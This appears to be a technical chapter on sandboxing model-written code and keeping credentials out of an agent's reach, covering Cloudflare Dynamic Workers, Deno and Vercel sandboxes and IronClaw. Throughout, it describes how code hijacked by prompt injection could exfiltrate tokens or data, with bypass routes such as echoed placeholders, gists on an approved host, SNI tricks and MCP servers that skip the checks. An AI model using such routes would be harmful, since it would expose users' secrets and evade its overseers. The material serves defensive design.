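Cloudflare offers a sandbox for generated code as a hosted service, whereas developers run Monty and micropython-wasm on machines they choose. Cloudflare's customers already run JavaScript programs, called Workers, in its data centres, each in a V8 isolate. A Dynamic Worker is a Worker that another Worker starts from text, such as a program a model has just written. The parent Worker chooses which objects the new program receives and whether it can use the network.

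Cloudflare announced the feature in September 2025 as the place to run programs for code mode, which it was promoting at the same time.

### One program instead of many calls

With ordinary MCP, a model requests a tool by writing a JSON message between special markers. The agent's application runs the tool and gives the result to the model, which then writes the next request. To copy a document from one service to another, the model has to read the whole document and write it out again.

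*Code Mode*, by Cloudflare engineers Varda and Pai, gives two reasons to have the model write a program instead. Models handle large, complicated interfaces better in code because they have trained on code from millions of open-source projects but on few tool calls, most of them artificial examples made by their developers. A program can also pass the result of one call straight to the next, so the model reads only the final result.

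Cloudflare's software reads the descriptions of the connected tools and converts them into TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. For a chat service, the model might see this:

```ts
interface ChatRoom {
  // Returns the newest messages, up to `limit`.
  getHistory(limit: number): Promise<Message[]>;
  // Adds a message to the room.
  post(text: string): Promise<void>;
}
```

The model then has a single tool, which runs a program against this interface. To find what one person wrote, the program can fetch a thousand messages and give the model only the twelve that match.

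Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) describes the same idea, which Anthropic had explored independently. In its version, the tools appear as files in a directory tree, and the model opens only the files it needs. In its example, an agent attaches a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript of a two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Anthropic also warns that code mode needs a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

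Code mode also makes it harder for users to supervise an agent. An application that asks Ana to approve each tool call can show her a message before the agent posts it. In code mode, the application receives a single call containing a program, and her approval covers everything the program does. To ask her about a particular step, the developer has to add an approval request to the function that carries it out.

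### What the savings measure

Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, say that converting an MCP server to TypeScript can cut token use by 81%. WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025) reports the same saving from a live demonstration in which two agents each created 31 calendar events. The ordinary agent made more than 30 separate calls, while the code-mode agent wrote a loop. The 81% figure therefore comes from one repetitive task that suits a loop unusually well, and the saving for creating a single event was 32%.

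Cloudflare's own API has more than 2,500 operations. Carey estimates in a later post, also titled *Code Mode*, that an MCP server with a separate tool for each operation would need 1.17 million tokens to describe its tools. Cloudflare's server has only two tools, `search` and `execute`, and describes them in about 1,000 tokens. The model writes one program to find the operations it needs and another to use them. In Carey's example, an agent setting up protection against a flood of hostile traffic needed four tool calls to find the right operations and read the current settings.

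This comparison covers only the tool descriptions, not the programs the model writes or the search results it reads. The larger server is also hypothetical, since its descriptions would not fit into a model's context. Anthropic's figure, a drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, likewise comes from an illustrative example.

Outside tests also show large savings. Alper, in a test for AIMultiple, found that code execution used 77% fewer tokens in total than ordinary MCP, and both completed every task. But the average task took 7% longer with code execution, perhaps because the model wrote more than twice as much text. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use many tools, found that code sharply reduced tool calls on the tasks where models always chose to use it, often with better results. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites a comparison of 14 models in which code did at least as well as JSON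 calls for 11 and worse for three.

### From text to running program

Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, the reference documentation, sets out how a parent runs a generated program:

1. The developer gives the parent a binding called a Worker Loader. It leads to no outside service and only lets the parent start other Workers.
2. The parent calls `load` with the program's text, an object called `env` that contains data and bindings, and a rule for outgoing requests called `globalOutbound`.
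3. Cloudflare starts a new isolate for the program, usually on the same machine as the parent and even on the same thread.
4. The parent calls a function in the program.
5. When the program calls a method on one of its bindings, the call travels back to the parent. The parent runs the method with its own keys and returns the result.
6. The program returns its answer, which the parent passes to the model.

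If the developer leaves out `globalOutbound`, the program inherits the parent's network access, which usually means the whole public internet. This default is risky because the program could send Ana's messages anywhere. Setting `globalOutbound` to `null` makes every attempt to open a connection fail. The developer can also send all requests through a gateway in the parent, which can refuse them or add keys to them. Cloudflare recommends blocking the network and granting access through bindings. Its code-mode library blocks the network by default, but developers who call the loader directly have to block it themselves.

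The parent can cap how much processor time the program uses and how many requests it makes. Otherwise the limits of the customer's plan apply. Cloudflare advertises an unlimited number of Dynamic Workers, but each request to the parent can use at most four different ones at once.

For programs that run repeatedly, `get` can keep an isolate in memory under an ID. The developer has to choose a new ID whenever the program or its bindings change. An ID based on the program's text alone would be dangerous, because a stranger who asked for the same program as Ana could reach an isolate that still held her bindings. `load` avoids this because it creates a new Worker every time.

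### Access to one chat room

Suppose Ana asks her agent what Ben has written in her book club's chat room. The chat service has given her a key that can read and post in all her rooms. The parent can narrow this to reading one room:

```js
import { WorkerEntrypoint } from "cloudflare:workers";

export class RoomReader extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async getHistory(limit) {
    if (!Number.isInteger(limit)) throw new Error("Bad limit");
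    const { apiKey, roomName } = this.ctx.props;
    return readFromChatService(apiKey, roomName, limit);
  }
}

export default {
  async fetch(request, env, ctx) {
    const program = await askModelForProgram(request);

    const room = ctx.exports.RoomReader({
      props: { apiKey: env.CHAT_API_KEY, roomName: "#book-club" },
    });

    const worker = env.LOADER.load({
      compatibilityDate: "2026-10-14",
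      mainModule: "agent.js",
      modules: { "agent.js": program },
      env: { CHAT_ROOM: room },
      globalOutbound: null,
      limits: { cpuMs: 50, subRequests: 10 },
    });

    return Response.json(await worker.getEntrypoint("Agent").run());
  },
};
```

`askModelForProgram` and `readFromChatService` stand for functions that the developer writes. The model's program might look like this:

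```js
import { WorkerEntrypoint } from "cloudflare:workers";

export class Agent extends WorkerEntrypoint {
  async run() {
    const history = await this.env.CHAT_ROOM.getHistory(1000);
    return history.filter(message => message.author === "ben");
  }
}
```

The key and the room's name are in `props`, which stays in the parent. The program cannot post, because `RoomReader` has no method for it. It cannot read another room either, because `getHistory` accepts only a number. Cloudflare's own example instead lets a bot post in one room under a fixed name.

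The parent checks that `limit` is a whole number because TypeScript's types have no effect once a program is running. Generated code can pass any value to a method that runs with the parent's rights. If `readFromChatService` put an unchecked value into a URL, a hostile program might be able to change which room the URL pointed to.

Cloudflare shows how a wrapper can divide one data store among many customers by adding a prefix such as `customer-1:` to every key that a program requests. Without the colon, customer 1 could request the key `2settings` and receive customer 12's settings. MCP's Filesystem server had much the same flaw with directory names.

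A binding can grant much narrower access than a list of permitted hosts. Wassette could limit a chat component to the chat service's host, but the component would still hold Ana's key and could use it in every room. Varda and colleagues argue that filtering web requests is harder than writing a wrapper, because the filter has to account for every header and parameter that might change what a request does.

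Cloudflare's own MCP server gives up much of this precision. Programs that run through its `execute` tool receive a general function that can send any request to Cloudflare's interface. This function lets Cloudflare cover 2,500 operations in 1,000 tokens, but the programs' access then depends on an access list, the permissions that the user approved when connecting the agent. If those permissions include changing a website's settings, a program that should only list the settings can change them too.

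### Why a binding is a capability

`CHAT_ROOM` identifies a room and carries the right to read it. Inside the sandbox, it is a stub, an object that forwards each call to the real object in the parent. According to Cloudflare, stubs have no global identifier and programs cannot forge them, so a program can get one only by receiving it. A program that learned the names of all Ana's rooms would gain no further access, because no function available to it accepts a room's name. Under Deno's flags, by contrast, a program can name any file and the runtime decides whether to open it.

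These references can also cross the sandbox's boundary in both directions. In Varda and colleagues' post, the full chat interface has a `subscribe` method that takes one of the program's own functions. The parent receives a reference to that function and calls it whenever a message arrives. The program receives an object that can only end the subscription. The JSON calls in micropython-wasm can't carry live objects like these.

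Every call runs in the parent, so the developer can make access revocable by having `getHistory` check a switch first, as with micropython-wasm. As with Monty, the developer also has to watch for methods that return more powerful objects.

Bindings also help prevent an old form of the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gives a web server an address on the company's internal network and the server, which is allowed to connect there, fetches it. Cloudflare's *Introducing workerd* (2022), which announced its open-source runtime, says that bindings make applications "totally immune" to this attack. The ordinary `fetch` function accepts only public addresses, and a program reaches each internal service through a separate binding. The protection fails if someone builds a binding that fetches any address it receives.

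Varda and Pai also say that a model "cannot possibly" write code that leaks keys. This is true of keys that stay in the parent, as long as no method returns one, but generated code can still leak other data. For example, if the program above also had a binding for posting in a public room, it could copy the book club's messages there.

A binding's method could require Ana's approval before posting anything, but Cloudflare's code-mode library stops programs after 30 seconds by default. Longer waits are possible with Cloudflare's Dynamic Workflows, which run a program in steps and save each step's result. A workflow can wait days for an approval, then reload the program and continue with the next step. With Monty's snapshots, the model doesn't have to divide its program into steps.

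### Speed and price

Cloudflare says that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a typical container, and uses a few megabytes of memory, a tenth to a hundredth as much as a container. Varda and colleagues don't publish a benchmark with these figures.

There is little independent evidence for the claim. Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare*, a comparison by a developer who uses the platform, gives start-up times of about one millisecond for isolates and two to three seconds for Cloudflare's containers. It isn't clear how Lumenize obtained these numbers. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted in *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing*, expects that real workloads will "validate or qualify" the claim. Pydantic's measurement for Docker would fit a factor of 100 if an isolate starts in about two milliseconds.

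The difference matters most for a service with millions of users, where memory and idle containers cost money. Fast starts also help security, because a developer who can get a new isolate in a few milliseconds has little reason to reuse one for several tasks.

Cloudflare charges $0.002 for each different Dynamic Worker that a customer loads in a day, after the first 1,000 in a month. This charge began on 26 May 2026. An agent service that ran 10,000 newly generated programs a day would pay as follows:

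| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One day, without the free allowance | 10,000 × $0.002 | $20 |
| A 30-day month | (300,000 − 1,000) × $0.002 | $598 |

The service would also need a paid plan. The plan includes 10 million requests a month, far more than these programs would need if each ran once. It also includes 30 million milliseconds of processor time, or 100 milliseconds per program, counting the time to start each isolate. (The customer's other Workers draw on the same allowances.)

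Varda and colleagues say that the loading charge is typically negligible beside the cost of generating the code. This seems right for a large model that reasons at length, but the charge, a fifth of a cent, could be a noticeable share of the bill when a cheap model writes a short program. Running one program 10,000 times in a day with `get` and a fixed ID is far cheaper than running 10,000 different programs, because Cloudflare counts it as a single Dynamic Worker that day.

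The low prices and short start-up times apply mainly to JavaScript, because Python programs start much more slowly.

### V8's weaknesses

Varda and colleagues acknowledge that V8 has security bugs more often than typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while a program runs, and makes assumptions about the program's data to make that code faster. If V8 wrongly assumes that a value is one type of object, the machine code can read or overwrite the wrong memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) notes that many of V8's security bugs begin as such logic errors. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not remove them, because the faulty memory access happens in the machine code that V8 generates.

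Dynamic Workers are especially exposed to such a bug because the generated program usually shares a process with its parent, which holds the keys that the bindings are supposed to hide. Cloudflare therefore adds several layers of protection.

Cloudflare patches V8 quickly, because V8's developers publish each fix openly and attackers can study it to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Its systems build a new version of the Cloudflare runtime as soon as a fix appears, and that version reaches production in under 24 hours, according to the company's *Security model*. Fast patching doesn't protect against bugs that only attackers know about.

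A second sandbox surrounds the whole process. Linux blocks all file operations and direct network access, so code that escapes from V8 finds an empty file system. It can communicate only with a few helper programs on the same machine, which check its requests. This protects the machine, but the escaped code may still be able to read the memory of other isolates in the process.

Cloudflare also separates its customers by how much it trusts them. Code from a new free account does not run in the same process as a large company's code. If a program behaves suspiciously, Cloudflare can move it to its own process.

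Two further layers protect memory within a process. V8's sandbox confines a program's objects to one region and replaces full memory addresses with positions inside that region. An attacker who corrupts a position can still reach only the program's own data. Cloudflare gives each isolate a separate region.

The other layer uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and blocks access from a thread without the matching key. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that only about 12 keys are free while a process may contain thousands of isolates, so many isolates have to share a key. If keys were assigned randomly, a stray read from one isolate into another would fail about 92% of the time. Cloudflare now assigns the keys in rotation, so that no two isolates with the same key are close together in memory. According to Corry and Gupta, this stops every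 attack that begins by corrupting data inside V8's sandbox and then tries to access nearby memory. An attacker who can already run machine code could switch the protection off.

### A leak between isolates

Cloudflare's own researchers have shown that these layers are necessary. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache. In a Spectre attack, a program uses these traces to infer data it isn't allowed to read. According to Cloudflare's security documentation, Workers resist the entire range of Spectre attacks, partly because programs can't measure their own running time.

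In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen report using one Worker to read a secret from another on Cloudflare's production servers. They controlled both Workers. Their attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy. At that rate, an attacker who had already located a 256-bit key could read it in about 21 seconds. An earlier attack on Workers leaked 120 bits per hour, so reading the same key would have taken about two hours.

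Cloudflare had a system for detecting such attacks, but it isolated a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and the attack program could run for hours. The company has since improved the system, and it added V8's sandbox and the memory keys after the research. It says the published attack no longer works and that it found no sign of anyone using the method over the previous three years. Schwarzl and Pedersen acknowledge that neither the sandbox nor the memory keys are a complete defence against Spectre. A developer with very valuable secret keys could keep them out of the parent, behind a service that runs elsewhere.

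### Isolates without Cloudflare

Anyone can run Dynamic Workers locally with workerd, the open-source version of Cloudflare's runtime. It has the same bindings and access rules, so a program that doesn't break out of its V8 isolate has no more access than it would at Cloudflare. But Cloudflare warns that workerd is not secure enough by itself to run code that may be malicious, and tells developers to run it inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine.

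On its own, workerd doesn't adequately protect against Spectre or against bugs in V8 or workerd itself. Anyone who runs it outside Cloudflare has to install V8's fixes and separate users by risk themselves. Cloudflare says it can't package its extra layers of protection for others because they depend on its own servers and release process.

A virtual machine makes up for much of this, but only if it separates the parent from the generated program. If the two share one virtual machine, a program that escapes from its isolate can still take the parent's keys. It is safer to keep the parent outside and give each user a separate virtual machine for generated code. Calls on bindings then have to cross between machines, and starting a virtual machine for each user loses some of the speed advantage of isolates. Developers can still use code mode, because Cloudflare's library accepts other sandboxes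 in place of Dynamic Workers.

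## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A binding keeps an API key away from generated code, but the code must be written to use the binding. Most existing programs read a key from an environment variable and send it with each web request. Credential injection lets such programs run without holding the key, because a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to each request on the way out.

### One issue in one repository

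Suppose Ana keeps the code for her book club's website in a GitHub repository, `ana/book-club`. A member emails her about a broken link. Her agent writes a program to report it as an issue, GitHub's name for an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. The program has to send this request:

```http
POST /repos/ana/book-club/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <Ana's token>

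{"title": "Broken link on the reading list"}
```

Ana's token can read and change all her repositories, including private ones. It is a bearer token, so GitHub accepts it from anyone who has it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that every action such a token permits looks equally legitimate to the service.

If the email contains injected instructions and the model writes a program that follows them, the damage depends on how the host supplied the token.

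If the token is in an environment variable, the program can send it to the attacker, who can use it from any computer until Ana cancels it, even if the sandbox has been stopped. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, adds that every program in the sandbox can read such a token. Keys also tend to end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found them in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

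With a placeholder, the environment variable holds a meaningless string, and a proxy replaces it with the token in requests to `api.github.com`. The program can't read the token, so the attacker gets nothing to use later. But while the sandbox is running, the program can make any request to that host that the token allows, such as downloading a private repository.

With a binding, the host gives the program one function, `createIssue(title, text)`, and keeps the token and the repository's name on its own side. The hijacked program can fill the book club's list with junk issues, but it can't do anything else with Ana's token.

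| | Environment variable | Placeholder and proxy | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program holds | The token | A meaningless string | A function that opens issues in one repository |
| Can it copy the token? | Yes | No, unless GitHub sends it back | No, unless the function returns it |
| What can it do at GitHub? | Anything the token allows | Anything the token allows at the approved host | Open issues in that repository |
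| How long does the attacker have access? | Until Ana cancels the token | While the sandbox runs | While the sandbox runs |
| Do existing programs work unchanged? | Yes | Mostly | No |

### Placeholders in Deno Sandbox

Deno launched Deno Sandbox in February 2026 for customers whose products run model-written code immediately, without human review. It runs each sandbox as a Linux microVM on Deno's servers. As Willison (2026), in *Introducing Deno Sandbox*, notes, the product is separate from the Deno runtime, and developers can control it from Python as well as JavaScript. Ana's host could start a sandbox like this:

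```js
import { Sandbox } from "@deno/sandbox";

await using sandbox = await Sandbox.create({
  allowNet: ["api.github.com"],
  secrets: {
    GITHUB_TOKEN: {
      hosts: ["api.github.com"],
      value: process.env.GITHUB_TOKEN,
    },
  },
});
```

The token then takes this route:

1. The host gives Deno the token and the list of hosts that may receive it. Both stay outside the microVM.
2. Inside the microVM, Deno sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a long string that begins with `DENO_SECRET_PLACEHOLDER_`.
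3. The program reads the variable and puts the string in the request's `Authorization` header, as it would with a real token.
4. The request passes through Deno's outbound proxy, which compares the destination with the token's `hosts` list.
5. If the destination is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token and forwards the request to GitHub.
6. If it isn't, the proxy makes no replacement, so an attacker's server could receive only the placeholder.

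The code contains two lists because `hosts` controls where the token can go, while `allowNet` controls where the program can connect. According to Deno's documentation, a sandbox has unrestricted outbound access if the developer leaves out `allowNet`. Hijacked code could then use Ana's token to download a private repository from GitHub and send the files to any server, all without exposing the token.

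A placeholder sent to the wrong host is also a useful warning sign. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes a similar product that lets developers choose the response. The proxy can block a request that carries a placeholder to an unknown host, or let a placeholder through in a log, where it does no harm. If an install script tries to send out a key during a release build, the proxy can shut down the whole sandbox, since nobody should trust the build's output.

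Placeholders work with most libraries because a library usually just copies the key into a header. They fail when a program has to calculate something from the key. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require a signature made with the key and reject one made with a placeholder.

The proxy also has to put the key where the service requires it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential vault that their own company sells. A request to an economic data service failed, though nothing leaked, because the vault put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address.

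The idea predates today's agents. *Tokenized Tokens* describes Tokenizer, a proxy that the hosting company Fly.io built in 2023 for its own web application. The application stores other companies' keys in an encrypted form that only Tokenizer can decrypt. It sends the encrypted key with each request to Tokenizer, which decrypts the key, adds it to the request and forwards the result. Tokenizer can also sign parts of a request for services that require signatures. An attacker who took over the application could address a request to their own server and collect the decrypted key there, so Fly.io let developers restrict each key to a list of hosts, the same rule that Deno now uses.

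### Cloudflare's outbound handlers

In April 2026 Cloudflare added outbound handlers to its Sandboxes, which give programs a full Linux environment instead of the V8 isolate of a Dynamic Worker. A handler is a JavaScript function that receives a sandbox's outgoing requests. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), it runs outside the sandbox but on the same machine, and it can log, change, refuse or answer each request. A handler for Ana's agent might look like this:

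```js
export class AgentSandbox extends Sandbox {
  allowedHosts = ["api.github.com"];

  static outboundByHost = {
    "api.github.com": (request, env) => {
      const { pathname } = new URL(request.url);
      const opensIssue =
        request.method === "POST" &&
        pathname === "/repos/ana/book-club/issues";
      if (!opensIssue) return new Response("Forbidden", { status: 403 });

      const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
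      headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${env.GITHUB_TOKEN}`);
      return fetch(request, { headers });
    },
  };
}
```

Here the program sends the request without a token or a placeholder, and the handler adds the token. The handler is also much stricter than Deno's host rule because it checks what the request does as well as where it is going. Hijacked code could not use it to read Ana's private repositories.

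Handlers can identify which sandbox sent a request, so a host with many users can add a different key for each user. The host can also swap handlers while the sandbox is running. In Cloudflare's example, a sandbox can reach GitHub and npm while it installs packages, and then loses web access. If Ana replaces her token, the next request uses the new one, according to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*.

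Nearly all web services use HTTPS, which encrypts the headers between the program and the service. To change them, Cloudflare has to intercept the encrypted connection:

1. Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for each sandbox. A certificate authority issues the certificates that prove a website's identity, and programs in the sandbox trust this one by default.
2. The program opens an encrypted connection to `api.github.com`. A Cloudflare process outside the sandbox answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate for that name from the new authority.
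3. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request. Cloudflare decrypts the request and passes it to the handler.
4. The handler adds the token and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

Attackers use the same technique to spy on encrypted traffic, so the authority's private key needs protection. Cloudflare keeps it outside the sandbox and never shares it between sandboxes. Programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site will refuse intercepted connections, and those with their own list of trusted authorities need extra configuration.

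### Vercel's rules

Vercel, another hosting company, offers what it calls credentials brokering for its microVM sandboxes. Its firewall also sits outside the sandbox and intercepts encrypted connections, but developers can write rules for it instead of functions. Under the format in Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, Ana's policy would be:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.github.com": [
      {
        "match": {
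          "path": { "exact": "/repos/ana/book-club/issues" },
          "method": ["POST"]
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer <Ana's token>" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The firewall applies the first rule that fits a request. This policy adds the token to requests that open an issue in Ana's repository, refuses all other requests to GitHub and blocks every other host. (A Vercel sandbox without a policy can reach the whole public internet, as in Deno Sandbox.)

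The final refusal is easy to forget. Without it, a request that fits no rule still goes to GitHub, but without Ana's token. Hijacked code could then add the attacker's token and upload Ana's data to the attacker's repository, much as a malicious Wassette component could. Vercel prevents this for requests that fit the rule, because the injected header overwrites any header of the same name that the program set.

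Vercel's rules originally covered whole hosts. In May 2026, Vercel added matching by path, method, query and header, which makes a policy like Ana's possible.

The firewall decrypts connections only to hosts that have such rules. For other allowed hosts, it reads the hostname that the program sends unencrypted when opening the connection. A program can send an allowed name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection. If the same servers run both sites, the request may reach the forbidden one. Vercel's remedy is to add a rule that rewrites the name inside the request, which makes the firewall decrypt the connection. Programs that reject the firewall's certificate will then stop working.

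Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found a way to get data out of a Vercel sandbox despite its list of allowed hosts, and that Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a fix.

### Filtering requests or writing an interface

Ana's rule shows why Varda and colleagues would rather write a wrapper than filter web requests. The rule allows only the request that opens an issue, but that request can also add labels or assign people, which the task doesn't need, and the rule doesn't check those fields. The wrapper `createIssue(title, text)` accepts only a title and text, so the agent can't use it to set labels or assignees.

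Filtering becomes harder as the task grows. GitHub's second interface, based on the query language GraphQL, uses the same path for every operation. Whether a request reads an issue or closes one is shown only in its body, so filtering by path can't separate the two. Filtering by method also leaves gaps. One of Cloudflare's sample handlers allows only GET requests, which normally fetch data without changing it. That would stop most unwanted changes, but a program could still send out private data by writing it into the web address.

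A developer who writes a narrow interface doesn't have to predict every request that might do harm. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) similarly recommends that a support agent helping one customer get a tool fixed to that customer's data, rather than one that accepts any customer's ID.

The argument for plain web requests is compatibility. Varda and colleagues accept that such requests may be preferable for well-known services, which models have learned to use in training, and for libraries built on a web interface. The argument is even stronger for command-line tools such as Git and npm, which send web requests and can't call a JavaScript binding. A coding agent can't do much without these tools, so a proxy with careful rules is the realistic way to support them.

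Code that a model writes for a single task is different, since the model can write it for whatever interface the host provides. Such code can use a narrow interface even inside a Linux sandbox. Cloudflare's handlers can answer requests to host names that don't exist on the internet, such as `my.kv`, which one of its examples uses for a data store. Ana's host could accept a title and text at `issues.internal` and open the issue in the book club's repository. A generated program in any language could use this address. If the host also blocked direct requests to GitHub, the program would have no more access than with the binding.

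### When the service returns the secret

Suppose a hijacked program opens an issue whose text is the placeholder. If the proxy replaced the placeholder everywhere, GitHub would receive an issue containing Ana's token, and anyone who could read the repository could copy it. The host rule would not prevent this because GitHub is an approved host.

Users raised this problem on the day Deno Sandbox launched, in johnspurlock's Hacker News thread *Deno Sandbox*. Luca Casonato answered for Deno that the proxy replaces placeholders only in headers. microsandbox does the same unless developers turn on replacement in URLs and request bodies. tptacek, whose company built Tokenizer, called the choice of where to allow replacement "the big bug class" in this design.

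Headers are safer because services seldom repeat them, though some debugging services do. Novita's *sandbox secret* describes a proxy that also searches responses for the real key and tries to change it back into the placeholder. This catches a key that is returned unchanged, but a user in the Hacker News thread pointed out that an attacker could look for a service that returns it altered, for example with the characters reversed.

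Cloudflare's and Vercel's proxies determine which header carries the key, so the program can't put the key in an issue's text. The key would still leak if an approved service returned the headers it received. A host should therefore never approve such a service for a secret, or use a wildcard that might match one.

Kenney and colleagues sent requests from a sandbox to three echo services, and none returned the credential. The vault passed all 16 of their security checks. But the echo services were not approved hosts, so the test shows that the rule restricting credentials to approved hosts worked. It doesn't show what an approved service could reveal. The researchers also didn't test redirects, which might carry a credential from an approved host to another one.

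### Approved host, harmful request

*Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a runtime for coding agents, gives an example of how a rule that checks only the host can fail. A proxy adds a GitHub token to an agent's requests only if they go to `api.github.com`. Hijacked code can still publish a private repository's code as a gist, a page for sharing text, because GitHub creates gists through the same host. The proxy is then a confused deputy, since it adds the token to a request that serves the attacker. The proxy in *Aegis OS* adds the token only if the path is also on its list and the content passes a check.

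A token with fewer permissions would limit the damage even if the proxy's rules failed. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their vault, on a scale that runs up to 25. The score for credential theft through another host fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a credential with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a token doesn't reduce what it permits.

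Ana can ask GitHub for a token limited to one repository's issues. She should do so whichever design she uses, because her private repositories would then be safe from this program even if it stole the token. The token would still allow more than the task requires, since it also permits changes to existing issues. *Beyond OAuth* argues that services typically offer permissions like this, which are limited to a type of operation but not to the particular repository, text or recipient that a task calls for.

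Access to the proxy must also be restricted, since any program that can reach it can use the keys behind it. On a machine with several agents, one agent's code might use another agent's keys by sending requests through that agent's proxy. *Aegis OS* prevents this by giving each sandbox a random password for its own proxy. Ubl and Arora recommend running the agent's software and the code it generates in separate sandboxes. If they share a sandbox, the generated code can use the agent's credentials through the proxy even though it can't read them.

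### Lists that grow

Ana's program needs one host, but the hosts a general coding agent will need are hard to predict. One user in the Hacker News thread asked how anyone could know which domains to allow. Another suggested starting with only the AI provider and adding a host only if the developer trusts it and can't do without it. That advice is sensible but harder to follow when each refusal delays someone's work.

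Every service added to the approved list is another place where data could go and another target that an agent could attack. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that code which takes over an approved service gains that service's access. A server that supplies software packages, for example, can often connect to the whole internet. GitLab recommends limiting which hosts such a server can contact and blocking the sandbox's access to its administrative functions.

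Hosts can allow access only while a task needs it. Vercel suggests adding a GitHub token while the sandbox downloads its repositories, then blocking all network access before untrusted code starts. This suits tasks with a clear set-up phase, but an agent that later needs another package will have to ask for access again.

An approval can also remain in effect after what was approved has changed. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, fixed in version 0.55.0, that let the supplier of an agent configuration obtain a developer's real API keys by updating it after the developer had approved an earlier version. A host should therefore tie each approval to a particular version and list of destinations, and ask again when either changes.

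## IronClaw, ToolPro and Hyperlight: three other uses of WebAssembly

Wassette runs WebAssembly tools in a separate server that any agent can use. IronClaw instead builds WebAssembly into a personal agent, ToolPro uses it to run an agent's programs at the web service they call, and Hyperlight puts the WebAssembly runtime inside a very small virtual machine.

### One web request in IronClaw

IronClaw is an open-source agent from the company NEAR AI that reimplements the idea of OpenClaw in Rust, with security as a main aim. Each tool call runs in a fresh Wasmtime instance, which IronClaw then discards. IronClaw's documentation lists four permissions a tool can receive: to read parts of the agent's workspace, send web requests to listed addresses, call certain other tools, and check whether a named secret exists. The tool can never read the secret itself.

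Suppose Ana installs a tool that opens issues in her book club's repository. Its permissions file might look like this:

```json
{
  "http": {
    "allowlist": [
      {
        "host": "api.github.com",
        "path_prefix": "/repos/ana/book-club/issues",
        "methods": ["POST"]
      }
    ],
    "credentials": [
      {
        "secret_name": "github_token",
        "location": "authorization_bearer",
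        "host_patterns": ["api.github.com"]
      }
    ]
  },
  "secrets": { "allowed_names": ["github_token"] }
}
```

The order of the steps below follows the diagram in NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, the project's front page:

1. The tool calls the host function `http_request` with a method, an address, headers and a body. It has no other route to the network.
2. IronClaw compares the request with the allowlist. It also refuses unencrypted connections and addresses that contain a user name, because a name such as `api.github.com` placed before the real host can fool a careless check.
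3. It scans the outgoing request for secrets.
4. It decrypts Ana's token and adds it to the `Authorization` header.
5. It sends the request to GitHub.
6. It scans the response for secrets before passing it to the tool.

The first scan has to run before the token goes in, or it would find the token in every legitimate request. The second scan catches a token that the service returns unchanged but, like Novita's proxy, would probably miss an altered one.

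The permissions file is an access control list, like Wassette's, but it covers paths and methods as well as hosts. The path is only a prefix, so the tool could also comment on existing issues, which the task doesn't require. By default, a tool gets 10 megabytes of memory, about one second of processor time and 60 web requests a minute, and IronClaw stops it after 30 seconds.

### Tools that go around the sandbox

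Pirch and colleagues observed that IronClaw uses this sandbox only for tools that the agent calls directly. If the agent reaches a tool through an MCP server, the server runs as a separate process with its own access to files and the network.

Suppose Ana also connects a GitHub MCP server and gives it her token. That server sends its own requests, so IronClaw doesn't compare them with the allowlist or scan GitHub's responses before the server receives them. A model following injected instructions can therefore avoid both checks by using the server's tools, without breaking out of WebAssembly.

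Complete mediation means that every access has to pass through a check. IronClaw provides this for its WebAssembly tools' web requests, but not for the agent as a whole. This is deliberate, according to the security reference for version 0.24.0 (IronClaw, 2026). IronClaw trusts the addresses of MCP servers because the operator chooses them. That is a reasonable basis for trusting the address, but a legitimate server will still carry out a harmful request from a hijacked model.

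The same reference describes another exception, for jobs that IronClaw runs in Docker containers. Their web traffic passes through a proxy that doesn't decrypt HTTPS connections, so it can't add tokens to them. A program in a container that needs a token for an HTTPS service has to fetch the decrypted token from IronClaw and hold it itself. WebAssembly tools avoid this because they hand over their requests before encryption.

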